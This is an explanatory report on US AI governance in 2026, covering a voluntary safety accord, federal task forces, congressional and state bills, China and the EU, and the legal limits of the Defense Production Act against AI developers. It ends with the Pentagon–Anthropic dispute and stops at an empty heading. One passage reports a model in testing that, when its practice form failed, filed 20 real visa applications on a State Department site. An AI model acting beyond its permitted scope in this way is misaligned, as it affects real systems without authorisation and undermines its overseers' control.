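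*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, like Biden's 2023 commitments. The accord is more specific than those commitments about who should check what. But the government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, and auditors who depend on companies for work may not be very tough on them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. Trump also signed an executive order on the same day, but it was about terminology. It required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

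On 3 December, after a meeting with the accord's signatories, the White House announced that each would hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and would "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company breaks them, but the accord sets no penalty for doing so.

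Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, according to the Hindustan Times, and David Sacks takes part from outside.

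The group adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that this began the 120 days the group has to settle how the government should handle AI, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. The assignment reflects both fears, since the report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models, as well as the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The group separately asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The White House says the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

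The Force's first case involved an Anthropic model that was being tested between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic reported the episode itself. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put Michael in charge of designing a reporting system. On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for incidents.

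Clayton's statements have been firmer than the rules behind them. According to MeriTalk (2026), he said of AI that hacks into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, although he did not want to hold companies back. If the February report recommends a reporting law, the visa forms will have advanced regulation more than Mythos did. But a recommendation isn't a law, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the Force had no durable strategy with authority from Congress.

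The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under a memorandum of 13 October. The memorandum gives it six functions, listed in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026):

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI
- preventing clashes between investigations
- recommending enforcement priorities
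- dealing with the Super Intelligence Force
- taking over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinating the department's civil lawsuits on AI
- writing guidance on prosecutions and advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation"

The task force is mainly meant to protect the American lead in AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Its two leaders report to Attorney General Todd Blanche. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes him on keeping the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". Prosecutors could in principle use existing law against a careless developer, but the stated aims focus first on outsiders who misuse or steal AI.

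### Congress, the states and a proposed ban

The most far-reaching bill in Congress is based almost entirely on fear of AI risk. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and stop work on advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The Standard reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or release such a system.

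The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or that can destroy or disempower humanity. Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

Neither bill has moved beyond its committee, and both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Sanders, who calls AI "a national emergency", plans to reintroduce the legislation, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He argues that Congress should act on the warnings of leading scientists even though they may turn out to be wrong. The usual objection is that companies abroad could continue doing what American law prohibited. A national ban could not prevent this without an enforceable international agreement.

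His party allies will have more power to help him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If Trump vetoed an AI bill and everyone voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override him.

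A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a better chance of passing. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July to regulate developers that use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. The original bill would have stopped states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of 19 November would set a national minimum and allow stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues note that it would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new AI models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

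States have gone much further than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed dozens of AI-related bills in September and sped up laws on registering AI auditors and setting standards for them. In November he released an expert panel's recommendations, which would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. They would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The same week, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, developers could face heavy costs for such attacks even without a new safety law.

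The White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI, usually by citing the AI race. Its executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with references to American leadership and "dominance across many domains". The order created a federal unit to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funds to states whose AI laws the White House considered onerous, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains.

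In February 2026 the White House also wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large developers. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

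This pattern is consistent with the four combinations of fear. Governors and state legislators have to answer for local harm but aren't responsible for the balance of power with China, so fear of losing the race should influence them less than it influences federal officials. Party politics also explains some of the pattern, since Newsom is widely expected to run for president, but it can't explain why a Republican in Utah wanted much the same rules.

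### China steers its companies

China has fewer constitutional limits on taking over a company, but it also has less need to do so. The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". The party and government can influence a company through data rules, security reviews, access to computing power, state customers and informal guidance. They also hold small stakes with special rights. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained a seat on its board.

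China also has binding rules on AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to keep its output within political limits. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register the algorithm. That is closer to licensing than anything in American federal law. The main fear behind these rules, though, is losing political control, rather than a runaway AI or a rival. Later measures, including rules for humanlike AI services that took effect in July 2026, deal with more familiar harms.

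Fear of losing the AI race is easier to see in China's limits on travel and acquisitions. According to press reports in early 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. When Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, China's commerce ministry soon opened a review of the deal. A state that can keep researchers at home and delay a sale has considerable control over a private company, even if it owns no shares in it.

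Beijing also has a reason not to take over its leading AI developers, since a takeover could drive away the ambitious engineers, outside research and commercial customers they depend on. The Cairo Review points out that Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talent and supporting private firms, which would make little sense if officials expected to get frontier AI by command. China therefore gives limited support to the prediction that strong fears lead to state control. The state does control developers, but most of the instruments it uses existed before the current competition in AI.

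### The European Union delays some duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Legislators added these and other rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the rules began to apply in August 2025.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed a different set of duties, on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The deadline moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of these uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission argued that technical standards weren't ready and that simpler rules would help European companies compete.

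Fear of falling behind thus weakened European regulation too, but the fear was mainly about growth and productivity. The EU has few frontier developers, and the delay left the duties on frontier models in place. Legislators relaxed the rules on dangers that seemed general and distant, but the same amendments banned AI tools that produce intimate images of people without their consent. Voters had just seen that harm in a scandal earlier in the year over such images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

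### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Rivals who both fear AI risk can talk to each other instead of racing. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to The Cairo Review, a dialogue on governing frontier models was under discussion when the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, primarily because of the AI model Mythos. After the presidents met again in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

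Neither limits what American or Chinese companies may build. They might still prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if AI agents can break into foreign systems without orders. A country that learns of a rival's accidents also has slightly better evidence of how careful the rival is. In the trust dilemma, such evidence could eventually make restraint easier, though there is no sign yet that it has.

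### Whether alarm led to binding rules

The US federal government has not turned these fears into a lasting general rule for AI developers. Mythos led to a voluntary order within about two months, the Hugging Face breach to a voluntary accord in eleven weeks, and the visa forms to a demand for disclosure within days. Keith (2026) noted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December. The restriction on Fable 5 came closest to being an exception, but it was temporary and left no general rule that other developers could consult.

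Eight months is a short time for Congress, however. The European duties on general-purpose models first applied nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, so it is too early to conclude that the shocks of 2026 will not lead to legislation. The shocks have already changed what Trump's officials are willing to consider, since his intelligence chief now talks about mandatory reporting.

The administration also did not move steadily towards takeover as its fear of AI risk grew. Its harshest threat against a developer, the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, came before Mythos and concerned military use, so alarm over that model can't explain it. Trump has taken an interest in public stakes in AI companies, but a president can want ownership for reasons unrelated to safety. Together, the two strong fears have so far produced early access, promises and informal pressure. These are at most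 forms of soft nationalisation, and the accord barely counts as one.

### What lobbying, jobs and electricity prices explain

Fear of losing the AI race does not explain the administration's chip policy well, since a government mainly concerned with staying ahead of China would be unlikely to approve these sales to Chinese companies. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Lau and colleagues.

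Lobbying seems to explain the sales better than strategy does, given how close Huang and Trump had become, though there is a strategic argument that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In November 2026 Huang resigned over a relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump then lobbied the board himself, and Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, so Congress may yet restrict sales out of fear of losing the AI race.

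The technology industry's lobbying has worked less well on legislators than where the president or a few officials could decide alone. The industry wants one set of national AI rules, and its trade group CCIA estimated, using its own assumptions about productivity, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA asked for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reported that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

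One federal step was almost entirely a response to electricity prices. In March 2026 Trump invited technology companies to the White House to commit to developing their own power generation. He was trying to ease tensions over data centres' effect on electricity costs, according to Boak and Daly (2026, *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices*).

The same anger helped the Democrats in November. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined the two, so we can't tell how many were thinking of superintelligence and how many of their electricity bills.

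Even data centres probably did not decide the election, since the exit polls analysed by CBS News (2026) point to inflation, the wider economy and disapproval of Trump. There is even less evidence about jobs. Sanders listed harm to jobs in his speech on the AI emergency, but none of the federal steps in the table was mainly meant to protect workers.

Lobbying therefore explains the chip sales better than either fear does, and household costs explain the power deal and much of the public anger. But neither lobbying nor household costs explains why an administration opposed to regulation wrote the June order, since the industry had not needed it and few voters were asking for classified tests of hacking ability. The two fears remain the best explanation for the order. Mythos frightened officials into acting, and the fear of losing to China was Trump's reason for keeping the order voluntary.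 The new Congress may have different priorities, because members elected because of anger about prices have a stronger reason to start with data centres than with the control of frontier models.

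## What does the Defense Production Act allow a president to order?

The Defense Production Act is the main law a US president could use to compel an AI company to do something. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that President Harry Truman could get weapons and materials made quickly. It had seven titles, each with a different set of powers, and Congress let four of them lapse in 1953.

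| Title | Power granted in 1950 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put defence orders first; allocate materials, services and facilities | In force |
| II | Requisition property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Pay companies to expand production | In force |
| IV | Control prices and wages | Lapsed in 1953 |
| V | Settle labour disputes | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VI | Restrict consumer and property credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
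| VII | Definitions, information gathering and other general provisions | In force |

The loss of Title II matters most for AI. Title II let the president take equipment, supplies and materials that the country urgently needed for defence, which would fairly clearly have included a developer's chips and servers. Without it, a president who wants to use the Act must rely on orders, payments and requests for information.

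### Title I: rated orders and allocation

The priorities power, one of two powers in Title I, lets the president impose rated orders on any company capable of doing the work. A company that receives one generally has to pass the rating on to its suppliers, so an order for an AI model could become an order for cloud computing and then for chips. The power doesn't cover employment contracts, so the president can't use it to make a particular researcher work.

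The allocation power lets the president decide who gets materials, services or the use of facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Officials used it in the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium between military and civilian production. Presidents have barely used it since, according to research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, cited in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Courts have therefore had little chance to decide its limits.

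Before using Title I to "control the general distribution of any material in the marketplace", the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that he can't meet defence needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute requires them only for this kind of market-wide control. The president would need to make them to ration AI chips across the economy, but not to issue a single order to one developer.

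Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison for its executives is serious, and the government can also ask a court to enforce the order. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein cites, therefore expects a company that objects to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days.

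The Act shields a company from damages claims for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court let McDonnell Douglas use this defence against Eastern Air Lines, which had received airliners late because military work for the Vietnam War came first. The court accepted that the defence could cover informal government requests as well as formal ratings. If a rated order slowed a business's access to a model, the business would probably have no claim against the developer. However, the protection doesn't reimburse a company for its own costs, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hercules v. United States* (1996).

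### Title III: money

Title III lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand production for national defence. It does not compel companies to accept them.

Presidents have used the act for many different industries. On 22 October 2026 Trump declared petroleum production and refining essential to national defence, which allowed him to offer financial incentives, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. He also waived the usual statutory requirements, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). These include an act of Congress for projects above $50 million, but a president can waive them in a national emergency or to prevent a severe shortage. BIC Magazine's *DOE deploys defense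 funds to resuscitate U.S. refineries* put the planned support for refineries at up to $150 million.

A president could make the same argument for data centres or chip factories, but the sums would have to be much larger to affect the industry. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Act in the 2027 financial year, but planned to spend more than half of it on chemicals, strategic materials, missiles and munitions.

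Officials have also used Title III to buy shares. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't explicitly authorise equity investments, and members of Congress have asked about the legal basis for the purchase.

### Title VII: definitions and information

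The other titles depend heavily on Title VII's definition of national defence, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure in 2003. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), a Cato Institute paper, criticises the result as a general tool of presidential intervention in the economy, used by both parties. Presidents have used the Act for baby formula and clean energy, so a developer would struggle to argue that AI with military uses falls outside the definition.

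Title VII also lets the president demand information from any person if he needs it to administer or enforce the Act. He can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. A person who refuses to cooperate faces a fine of up to $10,000. The government must keep most of what it learns confidential.

President Biden used this information power in Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report their training runs, their safety tests, who held their model weights, and how they protected the weights. Some Republicans called this overreach. Because the order only required reporting, it is a weak precedent for stronger measures, though Rozenshtein points out that it makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI at all.

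### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress missed the 2025 deadline, and the powers lapsed from October to November. A temporary law revived them until 30 January 2026, and the annual defence act of December 2025 extended them to 30 September 2026.

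Congress then moved the date to 11 December 2026 in one sentence of a spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The Act was therefore in force when he invoked it for petroleum in October. It was still in force in early December, but was due to expire within days.

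Congress could extend it again in a temporary spending law. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) considered this one of the likely outcomes for the many programmes that expire on the same day. Congress could also use the annual defence bill, which carried the extension a year earlier. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that the final text was expected within days.

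If Congress misses the deadline, the president can't issue new orders under Title I until Congress acts. A few provisions don't expire, including the protection from damages claims and the section on voluntary agreements between competitors.

### The bill to limit Title I to emergencies

The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would renew the law until 30 September 2031 and make it harder to use Title I. The president currently needs only to consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under the bill, he could use the priorities power only to address a national emergency he had declared, a natural disaster declared under the main federal disaster law, or a public health emergency.

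The limit is weaker than it sounds because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. They have declared dozens since the 1970s, and many have stayed in force for years. But the president would still have to connect the order to a particular emergency, which would be awkward if the real dispute was about the wording of a software contract.

H.R. 7688 would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000 and create a subcommittee of officials to study emerging technologies, including AI. It would prohibit the government from buying shares under the Act if the purchase left it with 15 per cent or more of a company. A president who wanted a stake that large in an AI developer would need some other legal authority.

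The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April 2026. The Congressional Research Service reported that nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by 13 August. The September extension changed the Act's expiry date but none of its powers. If the bill doesn't become law before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

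### Existing products and new ones

The Act's reach depends on what the government demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the Act in February 2026, the day after the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic. He asks whether the government can compel a company to supply a product it doesn't already make, and whether a given demand is for such a product.

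Government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, have read the act as letting them compel a company to make something new. Baker disagrees because the statute doesn't clearly give them that power. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support him, since they normally allow a company to reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply, though the department can direct otherwise.

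A company could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to say so clearly when it grants a vast power. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court had recently relied on the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. It is less useful against the Defense Production Act than against most laws, because Congress plainly meant the Act to let presidents direct industry. But it becomes more useful the further a demand goes beyond priority access to an existing product.

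### Reporting test results

An order to report safety tests would have the firmest legal basis of the six considered here. The president's power to demand information under the Act is broad, and Biden's order is a direct precedent. Agencies that plan to buy AI for defence also have an obvious reason to ask whether a model is reliable and whether outsiders can manipulate it.

A developer could reply that the president may collect information only to carry out the Act, which is about the country's capacity to produce what it needs for defence. A test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen reveals little about that capacity. On this view, general safety oversight needs its own law. The objection is stronger if officials want new tests, because a power to obtain information doesn't obviously include a power to order them.

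Developers could also object under the First Amendment, which gives some protection against compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. But those reports involved contested opinions about content, while most test results are factual, and Title VII reports are mostly confidential. A court would probably uphold a requirement to hand over existing test results if officials explained how they would use them for defence planning.

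### Priority on computing power

The government can use the priorities power in the ordinary way to have a company's computers run its work before other customers' work. Agencies already use rated orders for software and information technology services. Anthropic, for example, could have to process government requests before other customers' requests for a model it already sells.

An order for a large part of a data centre over several months is harder to justify. The developer could say that the computers are already running its next training run and that the order would delay its main product. But inconvenience is not a defence, since a rated order is meant to displace other work. The regulations let a company reject a delivery date it can't meet, but it must offer the earliest date it can.

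Officials trying to decide how much computing power every company receives would need the two scarcity findings if computing power counts as a "material". The government could argue that chips are materials but that renting time on them is a service, and the findings requirement doesn't mention services. A cloud company could answer that the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use. I think the company has the better argument, because otherwise the government could avoid the findings requirement by rationing the use of chips instead of the chips themselves.

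### A model without usage limits

A developer's contract may prohibit some uses of its model, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If the government demands the same model without those prohibitions, each side can describe the demand in a way that favours its own position.

The government would say that it is asking for an existing product, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. It could then rely on the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The company would say that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. It could add that the regulations allow a supplier to reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, though here too the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

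Bullock doesn't consider either side's argument a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. That seems right as a reading of the statute's text, but presidents have rarely used the power and courts have rarely interpreted it. The company would have a stronger case if it could show that it had applied the same limits to every customer, without waiving them for any.

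The First Amendment objection to the order is fairly weak. A company could argue that its usage policy expresses its values, but it would still be free to criticise the government, and the order would not change what the model produces.

### Retraining a model to remove safeguards

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a model may still refuse some of the buyer's requests even if the buyer gets the contractual limits removed. The government might therefore order the developer to retrain the model.

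The government does have an argument from the text. The Act defines services to include the development of a critical technology item, and officials could describe retraining a model that way. They could also say the company is plainly capable of the work, since it regularly trains models.

But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model offered on different terms, so Baker's objection is stronger here. Rozenshtein compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused because the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The comparison isn't exact, because the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure, while the Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion. The government would therefore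 start from a stronger position than the FBI did, but a court might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts its own product.

Retraining also raises the most serious First Amendment objection. If a developer's choices about what its model will refuse are editorial choices, the government would be forcing the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government could reply that a model used only inside a military agency isn't the company's public speech. It could cite the Court's 2006 ruling that law schools did not endorse the military by giving its recruiters access. That argument is much stronger for a separate military copy than for a change to the model everyone uses.

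### Stopping a training run

Rozenshtein doesn't discuss an order to stop training, the order that someone worried about losing control of AI would probably want most. The best support for such an order is in the Commerce Department's allocation regulations, which provide for directives that can require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or prohibit it from using particular facilities. A president could also argue that national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that a model capable of breaking into power grids threatens that infrastructure.

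The regulations, however, treat allocation as a response to shortage. Officials may stop one factory from using copper because another needs it for shells. If they halt a training run because the model might be dangerous, the idle chips don't supply anyone's defence needs, and the country ends up with less AI. A developer would argue that the government was using a production law as a licensing law, and that if Congress had wanted to let the president stop AI research, it would have said so clearly. The developer could also point out that members of Congress have introduced bills to ban such training, which would hardly be necessary if the president already had that power.

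The government could try to avoid this objection by issuing a rated order for the entire cluster and filling the cluster with defence work. If the work were real, the order might be lawful even if officials welcomed the delay to the training run. If officials invented the work to cause the delay, the company could argue that the order was a pretext, but it would have to prove this to judges who usually defer to the president on national security.

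### Handing over the weights

An order for a copy of the weights could be the most consequential of the six, because officials who held them could retrain the model themselves. The government would not need to compel the company's researchers to remove safeguards, and most of the First Amendment objection to forced retraining would disappear.

The government could justify the order by saying that the weights already exist, so it isn't asking for anything new. The Act's definition of materials includes products and some technical information. The government would pay for the copy, and the company would keep the original and could still sell access to it.

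Most frontier developers would reply that they sell access to a model and never the weights, so the order is for an item they don't supply. They could also point out that in 1950 Congress put the power to take property in Title II, separate from the power over contracts in Title I, and let Title II lapse three years later. Title II would have been largely unnecessary if Title I already allowed the president to make a company surrender its most valuable asset. I think this is the strongest objection to any of the six orders. It is weaker if officials want only a locked copy that runs on government computers, because that looks more like an ordinary software licence, and it hardly applies to a company that already publishes its weights.

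The Act's power to gather information is an even less promising way to obtain model weights. Biden's order asked companies to report who possessed the weights and how they guarded them, but it did not ask for the weights themselves. Officials could claim that weights are records they may inspect, but keeping and using a working copy would go well beyond gathering information.

### What a production law can support

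Orders for test results and priority access fit the Act well, because both help the government plan for or obtain what it needs for defence. An order to supply a model without usage limits is a borderline case. It gives the military more use of an existing product, but the dispute is about who decides how to use it, which Congress wasn't thinking about in 1950. Retraining produces something, so an order to retrain a model fits the Act's purpose better than its text. An order to hand over weights with the freedom to modify them is close to the requisition power that Congress gave up. An order to stop training for safety reasons runs against the Act's purpose of increasing production.

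The Act is therefore much more useful to a president who fears losing the AI race than to one who fears AI itself. It lets a president put defence work first and pay for more data centres. A president who wants to slow frontier development can do little under the Act beyond asking questions, and would need a new law.

However, a president may not have to win these arguments in court. Baker observes that merely having a power can give the government enough leverage to get a company's agreement without using it. The legal uncertainty may even help the government, since a company deciding whether to resist has to consider both the chance of losing and the consequences of fighting one of its largest customers.

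## What happened when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act?

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic dropped two limits on how the military could use Claude, its AI model. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth never issued an order under the Act. Instead he declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides were still in court over that decision in early December.

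### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, and rests mostly on facts neither side disputed.

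The Pentagon used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, under looser terms than commercial customers get. The terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

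In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, officials could not accept Anthropic's two restrictions without making an exception to the policy.

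### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or invoke the Act to force it to provide the model without the limits.

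Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted an order for his department to make the designation. He also told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies blocked Claude within hours, and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders.

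### What the designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation is close to the opposite of a rated order, because it keeps a company's products out of government work. On 3 March Hegseth made two designations under two different laws, the second of which is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
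| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the secretary may do | Exclude the supplier from national security systems | Exclude the supplier from the department's contracts and subcontracts |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful (August 2026) | Lawful (September 2026) |

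Both laws require the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Under the FASCSA order, the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. A contractor has to act only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

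The ban in Hegseth's post went much further, since it would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported it.

A designation also had a practical advantage over the Act. To use the Act, officials would have had to persuade a court that a production law lets them rewrite a supplier's terms of use, and then rely on a company they were forcing to cooperate. Stopping purchases was much easier, although it meant giving up the product they had been trying to get.

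### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's reply

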